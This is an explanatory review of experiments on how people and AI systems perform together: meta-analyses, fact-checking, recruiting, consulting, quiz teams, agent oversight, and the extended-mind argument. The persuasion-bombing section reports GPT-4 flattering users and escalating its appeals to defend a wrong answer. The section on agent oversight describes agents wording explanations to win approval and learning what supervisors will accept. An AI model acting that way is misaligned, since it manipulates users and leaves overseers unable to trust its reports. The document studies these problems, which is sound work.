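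Someone must also be able to tell whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right in each case. A person who recognised one review in ten and tossed a coin for the rest would be right 55% of the time. Most of their right answers would be luck, so nobody could know when to prefer their answer to the AI's. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at judging when to trust themselves. Guo and colleagues call the loss from choosing badly between the two answers discrimination loss.

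A formula can combine human and AI judgements. In research described by UC Irvine, people and an image classifier labelled distorted pictures, and each was sometimes confident about pictures the other was unsure of. A statistical model that combined their labels and confidence was more accurate than either alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) write in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that such synergy is well documented when a formula combines independent judgements. It is much less reliable when people see the AI's output and combine it with their own judgement.

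### What the experiments show on average

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments, which may measure performance in percentages, minutes or marks out of ten. Vaccaro and colleagues put these on one scale using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), with a correction for small samples. If people average 60 points alone and 65 with AI, and the standard deviation is 10, g is about 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 69% of people working alone.

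The 2024 meta-analysis covered 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments used older kinds of AI, such as classifiers. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23).

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) asked the same question about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Their AI agents search for papers and extract the results, repeating the process on a schedule to add new papers. The run of 26 October 2026 included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g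 = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

The two meta-analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is good evidence that the pattern is not limited to older AI. Their findings differ more on what makes teams do better or worse.

| Feature of the experiment | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Who is better alone | Synergy when people are better (g = 0.46), a shortfall when the AI is better (g = −0.54) | Larger gains over people alone when the AI is better |
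| Type of task | A shortfall in decisions (g = −0.27), a possible gain in creating content (g = 0.19) | The AI's lead over people is larger in decisions, and the two are closer in creating content |
| Dividing the work into subtasks | A possible gain (g = 0.22), from only four effect sizes | More augmentation and more synergy |
| Explanations from the AI | No clear effect | More augmentation |

The first row needs careful reading because when the AI is better, people gain more by following it, but the team also loses more whenever they wrongly overrule it. The 2024 result for experiments in which people were better than the AI is more encouraging, but it has not clearly carried over to generative AI. In the 2026 analysis of such experiments, people with AI did not beat people alone by a wide margin. This comparison also tests for synergy, since people alone did better than the AI alone.

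Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory. They tested each feature separately, although the features overlap, and did not correct for the number of tests. If experiments that divide the work also tend to use easier tasks or better participants, those differences may explain results attributed to the division of labour. About 93% of the variation in results comes from real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to what will happen in a particular hospital or law firm.

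The estimate for synergy also rests on 54 experiments, compared with 451 for augmentation. Most researchers who report that AI helped people did not check whether the people helped the AI. Removing eight outlying experiments reduces the shortfall from −0.35 to −0.20. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, so the estimated gain of 0.53 may be too high. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, and since peer review takes time, many probably tested models well behind those of late 2026.

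Extraction by AI agents could introduce errors. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had an AI from another company audit 30 papers at each stage. The second AI agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. These results are reassuring about copying errors, but less so about whether the agents missed eligible papers.

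Berger and colleagues argue that the experiments understate how well people can work with AI. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical study had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers had conditions with such feedback. Average synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. In experiments where the AI explained its answers, the gap was wider (0.30 versus −0.31).

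This makes sense if people need to see an AI succeed and fail before they can tell which cases it handles well. But none of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between them could explain the gap. Feedback is also often slow or absent in real work.

### Why people with AI fall short of the AI

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied the shortfall in a large fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and could win a further $20 for accurate estimates. The AI, GPT-4o without web access, gave a probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so about 80% of the statements given an 80% probability were true.

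In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability for each one. They were right 73.5% of the time, about the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by following the AI. When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. But when it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed the AI.

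People therefore gave the AI's confident predictions too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues traced this mostly to people's overconfidence in their own judgment. Participants were wrong about 16% of the statements they rated as certainly true and 29% of those they rated as certainly false. According to the researchers' model of how people combined the evidence, correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's underestimation of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. An earlier study found instead that radiologists discounted the AI but did not overrate themselves. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better but be warier of outside advice.

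People also tried less hard when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%. People who saw an AI prediction searched less and worked about a tenth faster than those who saw none. But the reduced effort had only a small effect on the quality of the information they gathered, so overconfidence did more harm.

The fact-checkers overruled an AI that was usually right, while Shaw and Nave's participants accepted answers from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. This may be because the fact-checkers saw only a number, not a fluent explanation, and learned the right answer after every statement. But both groups had trouble telling which of the AI's answers to trust.

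People can also misjudge how much the AI's opinion adds to their own. Alex Moehring, one of the fact-checking researchers, told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that people don't account for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. Moehring suggests training AI to focus on information that people are not already using, even if this does not produce the most accurate AI.

Concern for reputation can also keep people from using AI advice that would help them. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers to categorise images with AI recommendations and told them that an evaluator's approval could earn them a longer contract. Workers adopted fewer recommendations when the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, and they performed worse. When workers reject good AI advice, some of what looks like overconfidence may be a wish to look competent.

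### Choosing which cases to automate

If people do worse than the AI on some cases and better on others, a designer can let the AI decide the first kind and give people the second. To find the dividing line, Agarwal and colleagues estimate a curve, V(x). This is the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see that the AI puts the chance of truth at x. An AI acting alone would call a statement true when x is above 0.5 and false when it is below, so it would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The rule is then:

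automate the case if max(x, 1 − x) > V(x); otherwise give it to a person

For example, suppose the AI is right 90% of the time when it shows 90% confidence, but people who see that figure are right only 83% of the time. The AI should decide those cases. When the AI shows 50% confidence and is right 50% of the time, a person should decide if people who see that figure are right 62% of the time.

The designer must also choose what to tell people about the cases they receive. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability the AI's message conveys, whatever its wording. Under this assumption, one experiment in which people see exact probabilities can predict their accuracy with vaguer messages. If people's average accuracy on statements rated 40% and 60% is higher than on statements rated 50%, showing the exact figures is better than describing both groups as "about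 even". The measured accuracy curve had roughly this shape throughout, so the best policy was to show the exact probability for every case people received.

In the second stage, 2,000 other people tried five policies.

| Who decides | What people see from the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide every case | Nothing about the individual statement | 68.9% |
| People decide every case | Exact probability | 72.3% |
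| People decide every case | One of three probabilities (low, middling or high) | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Only the average probability for the cases they receive | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Exact probability | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. Showing its predictions to people who made every decision therefore produced augmentation but not synergy. Letting the AI decide the cases where its confidence was high produced synergy, with a gain of 1.6 points over the AI alone. Nearly all of that gain came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's probabilities for the cases they kept added 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

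Combining people's own probability estimates with the AI's would not have helped much either. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best statistical formula using both would have reached 75.3%, barely above the best policy they tested.

Most of the method's predictions were close, but people who saw nothing from the AI did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because statements on which the AI was confident were also easier for people. The method does not account for this, and its predictions could be further off when the human and the AI have much of the same information. It also needs cases with known answers to estimate the curve. The researchers have so far tested it only on true-or-false questions, and a lawyer could not use it to decide which paragraphs of a contract to draft personally.

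### The recruiters who "fell asleep at the wheel"

A better AI could make the team worse, because people tend to relax when an AI seems reliable. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* gives a simple model of how this might happen. A person checks a case only if the remaining risk of error is large enough to justify the effort. Suppose that threshold is 10%. If an AI leaves a 12% risk, the person checks and, in the model, always finds the right answer. If a better AI leaves an 8% risk, the person accepts its answer and is wrong 8% of the time.

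To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose candidates for interview on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters worked either without AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always, and they knew which they had. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback, and the other 32 counted.

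| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interview decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75% AI clearly spent longer on each application. They also did better on a ten-point score that gave extra credit for being confident and right, though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with more controls). The one-point difference between the two groups on interview decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52).

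Retellings of the experiment tend to omit this distinction. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 article from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, calls the results "clear and striking" and reports that recruiters with the worse AI outperformed those with the better one. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than even those with no AI. In the experiment, their decisions were slightly better than those made with no AI, although this difference could also be due to chance.

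Collins objects mainly that the popular lesson leaves out how accurate the AI was on its own. The better AI was right 85% of the time, but recruiters who used it were right 74% of the time. Overruling it lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, so Collins concludes that they deferred to it too little. Even recruiters whose AI was almost always right overruled it so often that they were right about 85% of the time. Recruiters with the AI that was right 75% of the time took 50% longer than people without AI and were about as accurate as the AI alone.

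Collins also points out that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. They described the better AI as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the worse one as performing "well" and making "some" mistakes. Nobody can tell which words made recruiters more or less careful, and a plainer description of the better AI might have kept them alert. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but thinks the difference in time is more likely to.

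The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people look less closely when they believe an AI is good, but weak evidence that a worse AI leads to better decisions. Dell'Acqua's model also assumes that people who make the effort always get the right answer, whereas these recruiters were wrong more than a quarter of the time without help. The model fits better where a careful person can find the error, as when a pharmacist checks a prescription against a patient's list of allergies.

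### When the AI is better at most of the task

A common argument for keeping people involved comes from freestyle chess, in which teams of people and computers beat the best software. Collins (2017), in *Humans vs algorithms*, contrasts this with a long line of research showing that even simple formulas outperformed human experts. Both findings can hold, because a person can improve a strong system's results only while they can still spot its mistakes.

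Agarwal and colleagues estimated how this changes as AI improves. They kept their measurements of how people respond to a given probability and replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. With web access, the new model alone classified 86.4% of a sample of statements correctly. Under the best policy, people would decide 13.9% of cases, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and their contribution to accuracy would shrink from more than two percentage points to less than half a point. If people made every decision after seeing the new model's probabilities, accuracy would be 83.0%, more than three points below the AI alone.

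No new participants took part, so the estimate assumes that people would treat a stronger AI's "90%" as they treated GPT-4o's. The remaining human contribution is also uncertain, because when the researchers checked 20 of the new model's apparent mistakes, 12 came from statements with wrong or ambiguous labels.

Even a good reviewer will find it hard to improve on a very accurate AI. Suppose an AI makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 cases. A reviewer who catches 90 of them but wrongly overturns 1% of the right answers will introduce 99 new mistakes, leaving 109. To do better than the AI alone, the reviewer needs to be very selective about when to intervene, or to have information the AI lacks. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends finding out which party has information the other lacks, and when to collect independent judgements, before deciding who reviews what.

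Some reasons for keeping a person involved do not depend on accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation, and that an AI's aims may not match human values. A high test score gives little reassurance about an AI's aims, because the test may not measure what people care about. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were scored only on finding good mathematicians, while an employer may also owe applicants a fair hearing. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that society may prefer people to make certain final decisions.

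Such reasons can justify accepting more errors, and experiments can measure how many. Having people make every decision would cause about 34 extra mistakes per 1,000 statements, according to the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. That might be acceptable for keeping prison sentences in human hands, but not for having people filter spam. People can also keep control by setting the rules, auditing samples and hearing appeals instead of deciding each case. If the purpose is accountability, the person needs enough time and information to change a decision, or they will be blamed for mistakes they had no real chance to prevent.

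## Dividing the work or merging the reasoning

Whether someone has a real chance to catch an AI's mistake depends partly on how the two share the work. In divided work, person and AI do separate tasks, and one hands a finished piece to the other at a known point. A lawyer who has an AI list every deadline in a contract, then checks the list and writes the advice, has divided the work. In merged reasoning, both contribute to every step, so it is hard to say afterwards which parts came from whom. The same lawyer might talk the whole case through with the AI, each reply shaping the next question. (Kitcher's scientists also divided their labour, but between rival methods, not between the steps of one task.)

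### One memo, two ways of working

Suppose an analyst must advise a company which of three clothing brands to invest in, using a sales spreadsheet and notes from interviews with managers. Brand B's sales grew fastest, but one manager says most of that growth came from a single order that won't recur, so brand A is the better choice.

| Step | Divided work | Merged reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the material | The analyst reads the interviews and could spot the remark about the order | The analyst pastes everything into a chat and asks what stands out, and the AI's summary leaves out the remark |
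| Calculating growth | The AI calculates growth rates, and the analyst could check a few against the spreadsheet | The AI calculates growth rates and adds that B looks strongest, and the analyst could check the figures, but they are correct |
| Choosing a brand | The analyst compares the figures with the interviews and could see that they conflict | The analyst asks about the risks of investing in B, and could ask for the case for A instead |
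| Writing the memo | The AI polishes the analyst's draft, and the analyst could compare the two versions | The AI writes a draft and the analyst revises it, with no version of their own to compare it with |

In the merged version, the AI's first reply introduces the mistake, and every later step builds on it. The analyst may correct a dozen details and feel they have checked the memo thoroughly. But all those corrections concern a question that has already been narrowed to brand B, and the surest way to find the mistake is to go back to the interviews.

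Dividing the work also has a weakness, because the analyst must divide it well. If they skim the interviews and miss the remark, an AI that received only the spreadsheet can't point it out, though it might have in a merged conversation. The analyst also needs to know beforehand which steps the AI does well. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 meta-analysis found more synergy in experiments that divided the work, but researchers, not users, usually chose the division.

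### Consultants inside and outside the AI's competence

The brand memo resembles a task from a large experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports how using GPT-4 affected the consultants' work. The "jagged frontier" is the boundary of what an AI does well.

The final version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published in *Organization Science* in 2026, covers 758 consultants. About half developed an idea for a new shoe, answering up to 18 questions that ranged from listing ideas to writing a press release. The researchers had tested these questions beforehand to make sure GPT-4 handled them well. The other consultants recommended one of a company's brands to its chief executive. The researchers wanted this second task to be one that people would do well but GPT-4 would get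 wrong without a lot of guidance. The task's spreadsheet looked complete, but its interview notes contained details that changed the answer.

Everyone first did a similar task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course on how to prompt it.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe task: quality out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
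| Shoe task: questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand task: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Brand task: coherence and persuasiveness out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Brand task: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

On the shoe task, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more questions than those without it, worked about 25% faster and produced better answers. The half who had done worse on the first task gained more, but the stronger half gained too. On the brand task, consultants with AI were right 19 percentage points less often. The course seems to have made this worse, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p between 0.08 and 0.10).

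The AI also made wrong recommendations look better. Graders who did not know the correct answer scored each memo for clarity, coherence and persuasiveness. Based on the estimated effects, wrong memos written with AI scored about 7, higher than the average of 6 for correct memos written without it. An executive who saw only the finished memos might well have preferred the wrong ones.

The loss of 19 points comes from a single task that the researchers designed around the weaknesses of the April 2023 version of GPT-4, so it doesn't estimate AI's general effect on consultants' accuracy. A current model may well identify what the interviews imply. The experiment shows that skilled people working in their own field can fail to notice when they have crossed the frontier, but it can't show how often they cross it.

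### Cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators

Randazzo and colleagues analysed nearly 5,000 exchanges between GPT-4 and 244 BCG consultants working on a brand task like this one, in the working paper *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators* (December 2025). The consultants worked in three ways, which differed in who decided what to do and who decided how to do it, according to *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (2026), an article by Candelon, Kellogg and two others from the research team.

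| | Cyborgs | Centaurs | Self-automators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of consultants | 60% | 14% | 27% |
| Who decided what to do | The person | The person | The AI |
| Who decided how to do it | Largely the AI | The person | The AI |
| Accuracy | Lower than centaurs | Highest | Lower than centaurs |
| Persuasiveness | High | About equally high | Lower |
| Skills gained | Working with AI | Knowledge of the subject | None |

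Centaurs divided the work. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, gives the example of a consultant who asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel. Cyborgs merged their reasoning with the AI's. They used the AI at every stage, gave it roles to play, questioned its output and asked it to check itself. Self-automators pasted all the material into one or two prompts. Of these, 44% handed in the result unchanged, and the rest made only superficial edits. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *3 ways to use AI* that self-automation is probably more common in many workplaces than it was in the study, because these consultants were unusually diligent and knew researchers were watching.

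These 244 people seem to be the two AI groups from the first experiment's brand task, which had 125 and 119 members. If so, 65% of them recommended the right brand. Centaurs were the most accurate, so the cyborgs and self-automators together can't have averaged more than 65%. Only about 34 people were centaurs, so even if all of them were right, the others must have averaged about 60%. Either way, the others did much worse than the consultants without AI, who were right 84.5% of the time.

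The consultants chose their own way of working, so the centaurs' results don't show that other people should work as centaurs. The centaurs may have been better analysts to begin with. Some may also have worked that way because they had already found the answer, since a consultant who spotted the crucial interview remark early would have had less reason to discuss the choice of brand with GPT-4. In interviews, some centaurs said they were trying not to rely on AI too much, which suggests a difference in attitude as well. Researchers would have to assign the way of working at random to find out whether it matters. The task also favoured people who kept GPT-4 out of the main decision, because the researchers had chosen a problem it tended to get wrong, and cyborgs might have done best on the shoe task.

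The claims about skill need similar caution. Candelon and colleagues write that cyborgs maintained their subject knowledge while learning to work with AI, and that centaurs deepened theirs. If these were the same sessions, they lasted about half an hour on average, which is enough time to learn a formula or a prompting technique but not to become a better consultant.

### Checking the AI by asking the AI

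Cyborgs tried to check the AI's work by asking GPT-4 to validate its answers and pointing out contradictions, but Candelon and colleagues report that its confident justifications sometimes convinced them of a wrong answer. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a related study of 72 BCG consultants who challenged GPT-4 during a brand task. GPT-4 first responded with more statistics supporting its original recommendation. When consultants pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the recommendation. It then used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user.

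Stephen Downes, a writer on education, objects that GPT-4 is a dated model and doubts that the business case has one correct answer. A catalogue of tactics also doesn't show how often they changed anyone's mind, and an adviser that is right should defend its answer. Still, the study points to a practical problem with merged reasoning. If the AI has overlooked a remark in the interviews, asking it whether it is sure may only produce a more persuasive argument for the same mistake. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and having separate AI systems criticise the output. For the brand memo, the simplest outside check is to reread the interviews.

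### Delegating a question or adopting an answer

A person can delegate a question to an AI without seeing its answer, or decide whether to adopt the answer after seeing it. Delegating depends on a judgement about the system, while adopting also allows a judgement about the particular answer. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied both decisions in the same people during a quiz competition. Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams and played 24 matches alongside 16 AI agents.

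In each round, a moderator read a question aloud, starting with the hardest clues. Any player, human or AI, could buzz in and had to answer at once. A wrong answer shut the whole team out of the question. The team could control an AI teammate only by muting it for the rest of the game, which one team asked to do after its AI answered "Willy Wonka" to a question about Christ. These muting decisions are the study's 387 delegation decisions.

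A team that answered correctly got a three-part bonus question. For each part, the players agreed on an answer by themselves, then saw the answers of two AI teammates, with explanations and confidence scores, and settled on a final answer. This produced 1,440 adoption decisions. Muted AI teammates still gave suggestions on bonus questions, so a team could reject an AI as an independent player but keep using it as an adviser.

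Muting the AI helped eight of the nine teams. According to the study's preprint, whose figures differ slightly from the published ones, teams captured 79% of the extra points they could have gained with perfect foresight. But only 9% of mutings came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, often after the AI had already lost the team points. Some of this delay is to be expected, because a team can hardly know that an AI is unreliable before it has made mistakes.

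Teams were very good at deciding when to adopt an AI's answer. In the preprint, teams alone were right on 43% of the bonus parts and a randomly chosen AI teammate on 59%, while the final answers were right 82% of the time. Picking the correct AI answer whenever either AI had one would have scored 78%. Teams also got better at choosing between two AIs that disagreed, going from 27% right to 75% over the competition. In the published version, Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.7% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer, and that a wrong one misled them 1.5% of the time.

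Teams did much worse when one AI agreed with their wrong answer, failing to adopt the other AI's correct answer 60.7% of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but some of these choices were probably reasonable. Siding with the majority is often best when the team and one AI agree, and the players could not reliably tell that this was an exception.

The study can't show whether delegation or adoption is better in general, because the two kinds of question had different rules and scoring. Trivia also suits adoption unusually well. Someone who can't recall a composer's name may recognise it immediately when an AI suggests it, but few people can recognise the right investment that way.

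The best AI for one of these roles may not be the best for the other. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models did work tasks alone with how well they helped a worker do them. The best model at working alone was not the best helper on five of the seven tasks, and on three tasks the worker did better with no help than with any model's guidance. A company that picks an assistant by its score on solo tasks may therefore miss the one that would help its workers most.

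### What someone needs to check an agent's work

When an agent carries out a long task, the person delegates many choices at once and then has to decide whether to adopt the finished product. Suppose an agent writing the brand memo makes 200 choices, such as which years to compare and how to treat missing figures. If each choice has a 99.5% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 are right is about 37%. If there is one error and the analyst checks 20 choices at random, they have a 10% chance of finding it. The analyst needs to know which choices to check, but may not be able to tell from the finished memo.

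Lumbroso (2026) argues in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that much human oversight of agents requires a person only to approve or reject the output, which they can do without understanding it. An agent's explanation may not help if it is worded to win approval rather than to inform. For example, "I kept the newer version of the file" could be a true account or a way to prevent further questions, and a reader can't tell which from the sentence alone. Lumbroso wants agents to give a reason for every consequential choice and the condition under which they would have chosen differently, both in a form that somebody else can test.

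For the brand memo, the record might read: "I recommended B because its sales grew fastest. I would have recommended A if most of B's growth had come from one-off orders." The analyst now knows what to look for in the interviews. They can also test the record by changing the data so that B's growth clearly comes from one-off orders, then running the agent again. If it still recommends B, the stated reason did not decide the choice. The agent may invent a condition, but this test can expose that, and the analyst could not run it if the record gave no condition.

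Evidence of the result itself also helps, such as the source of each figure in the memo. When Lumbroso had AI agents build a mobile app in a programming language he didn't need to read, they returned screenshots, and he tested each thing the app was supposed to do. He could confirm that the app served its purpose, but he could only read and question the agents' technical reasons, not verify them. A list of what the agent did not check helps too. If it includes "I did not confirm the 2022 sales figures with the finance department," the analyst knows where to start.

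Such records matter more when agents supervise other agents. Each agent may learn what the agent above it will approve, which is not the same as learning to do the task well, and a person at the top receives only a chain of approvals. If the agents record their reasons, someone with the knowledge to judge those reasons can examine them at any level.

Lumbroso's evidence comes mainly from his own projects, and he acknowledges that a skilled person working with a capable model might have got good results anyway. The proposal also relies on somebody to decide which choices were consequential. This leaves a gap where it matters most for the brand memo, because an agent that never noticed the manager's remark will not list ignoring it as a choice. A record of decisions makes bad reasons easier to find than missing ones, so the analyst still has some reason to read the interviews.

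### Could the AI be part of the person's mind?

Merged reasoning has so far looked like a way to lose track of errors, but a well-known argument in philosophy suggests that merging with tools is simply how people think. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, begin with Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Rotating a shape on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it in the mind takes about one second. Players therefore press the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant did this job, we would call it thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the head.

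They then extend the argument from thinking to belief. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address and goes there too. The argument runs as follows:

1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, because the information was stored in her memory, ready to guide her actions.
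2. The entry in Otto's notebook is stored and guides his actions in the same way.
3. Information counts as a belief because of the role it plays, not because of where it is.
4. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and part of his mind is in the notebook.

Critics can object that Otto might lose the notebook or be unable to read it in the dark. Clark and Chalmers answer that Inga's memory also fails at times, such as when she is drunk, and nobody concludes that she has no beliefs.

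Andy Clark has since applied the idea to AI. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) describes building "hybrid thinking systems" as part of human nature and suggests rethinking the threats and promises of AI in that light. In an interview quoted by Downes (2025), Clark says he expects people to extend their minds routinely with personalised AI. On this view, a cyborg who can't say which ideas were theirs has no more reason to worry than a mathematician who can't separate their own thinking from their work on paper.

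Clark and Chalmers identify four features that make Otto's case convincing. A chatbot has some of them, depending on how a person uses it.

| Feature of Otto's notebook | Does a chatbot have it? |
|---|---|
| Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant | Only for very heavy users |
| The information is directly available without difficulty | Usually, but an answer may not exist until someone asks, and may differ the next time |
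| Otto automatically endorses what he finds | Yes for people who accept its answers without scrutiny, no for people who check them |
| Otto consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is there because he did | Not for a new answer, but possibly for saved notes that the user has checked |

The third feature, automatic endorsement, causes trouble for anyone who uses the argument to defend merging. It is sensible for Otto because he vetted the entries when he wrote them, which is the fourth feature. Automatically endorsing a new answer from a chatbot is close to what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. By this test, a careful user who checks the answer has a less fully extended mind than a careless user does. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the fourth feature is necessary for belief, but without it the test would favour the careless user even more. In 1998 they thought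 the internet would probably fail several of the conditions, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them.

A defender of merging can still rely on the Tetris argument, which concerns thinking and does not require stored beliefs. A conversation in which a person and an AI work through the sales figures may count as shared thinking even if the person questions every reply.

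The main objection is that a notebook doesn't reason. It gives Otto back what he wrote, whereas a chatbot composes something new, can argue for it when challenged, and may change when the company that runs it updates the model. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) likewise argues that generative AI goes beyond the extended mind and needs its own concept. It discusses risks including unequal power between person and AI, and loss of creative ability.

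But Clark and Chalmers already allow for extensions that reason. They suggest that, with enough trust, reliance and access, a person's beliefs might be partly stored in a spouse, a secretary or an accountant, all of whom can reason and mislead. Notes can mislead too. New Scientist describes a 2019 experiment in which volunteers typed out a list of words to help them remember it. When researchers planted an extra word in the saved list, the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along. So the ability to mislead doesn't show that something is outside the mind.

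The possibility of error gives people a reason to check a source, whether or not it is part of the mind. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who wrote down 51st Street by mistake. His notebook is as much a part of his mind as Otto's is, but he walks to the wrong place. Likewise, if GPT-4 was part of a cyborg's mind during the brand task, the cyborg still recommended the wrong brand. The argument can show that merging is not a fault in itself, but it doesn't establish that the results are reliable.

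It also does not settle whether merging is harmless over time. Clark and Chalmers accept that a person does worse without the tool, just as they would without part of their brain. Otto would do badly without his notebook, but no worse than if he had never kept one, so he is not cognitively dependent on it. A consultant who has spent years reasoning with an AI might be dependent on it if they have stopped practising the analysis themselves.

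## What the AI shows: explanations, confidence and sources

People judge an AI's answers partly by what appears beside them on the screen. Suppose a tenant uploads a lease and asks a chat assistant how much notice they must give before moving out, and it answers "one month". Designers can add an explanation, a confidence score or a source to that answer, or have the assistant decline to answer when it is unsure.

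| What the tenant sees | How it should help | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation: "Clause 8 sets the notice period" | The tenant notices that clause 8 covers the landlord's notice, not theirs | Wrong answers come with explanations that sound just as good |
| A confidence score: "60% sure" | The tenant reads the lease before acting | The score is as high for wrong answers as for right ones |
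| A source: a link to the relevant page | The tenant looks up the notice period | The tenant treats the link as proof and never opens it |
| An abstention: "I can't tell from this lease" | The tenant asks the letting agent | The tenant guesses, or stops consulting the assistant |

An explanation can be good in one respect and bad in another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* separates faithfulness (whether the explanation matches how the model reached its answer), plausibility (whether it makes sense to a reader) and utility (whether it helps the reader achieve a goal, such as deciding well). The tenant can directly judge only plausibility.

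### Explanations that persuade

Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people using it. In one of them, people spotted fake reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, which was right 87% of the time by itself. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their score, including an explanation that contains no useful information.

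Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases where the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered the law school test questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review that supported the recommendation or a short written argument for the answer to the law question.

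The explanations did not measurably improve accuracy on the reviews, and they had not raised scores on the law questions either. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, compared with 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. Explaining the AI's recommended answer again helped when that answer was right and hurt when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

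The researchers also tried a more cautious design, which showed arguments for the AI's two leading answers whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed less with the AI's low-confidence answers but were no more accurate overall. To benefit from doubting an answer, a person has to be able to find a better one. Explanations hand-picked by a researcher did no better, though people liked them. In the beer task, 70% of participants who saw hand-picked explanations said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. Designers who rely on user ratings could easily conclude, wrongly, that such explanations work.

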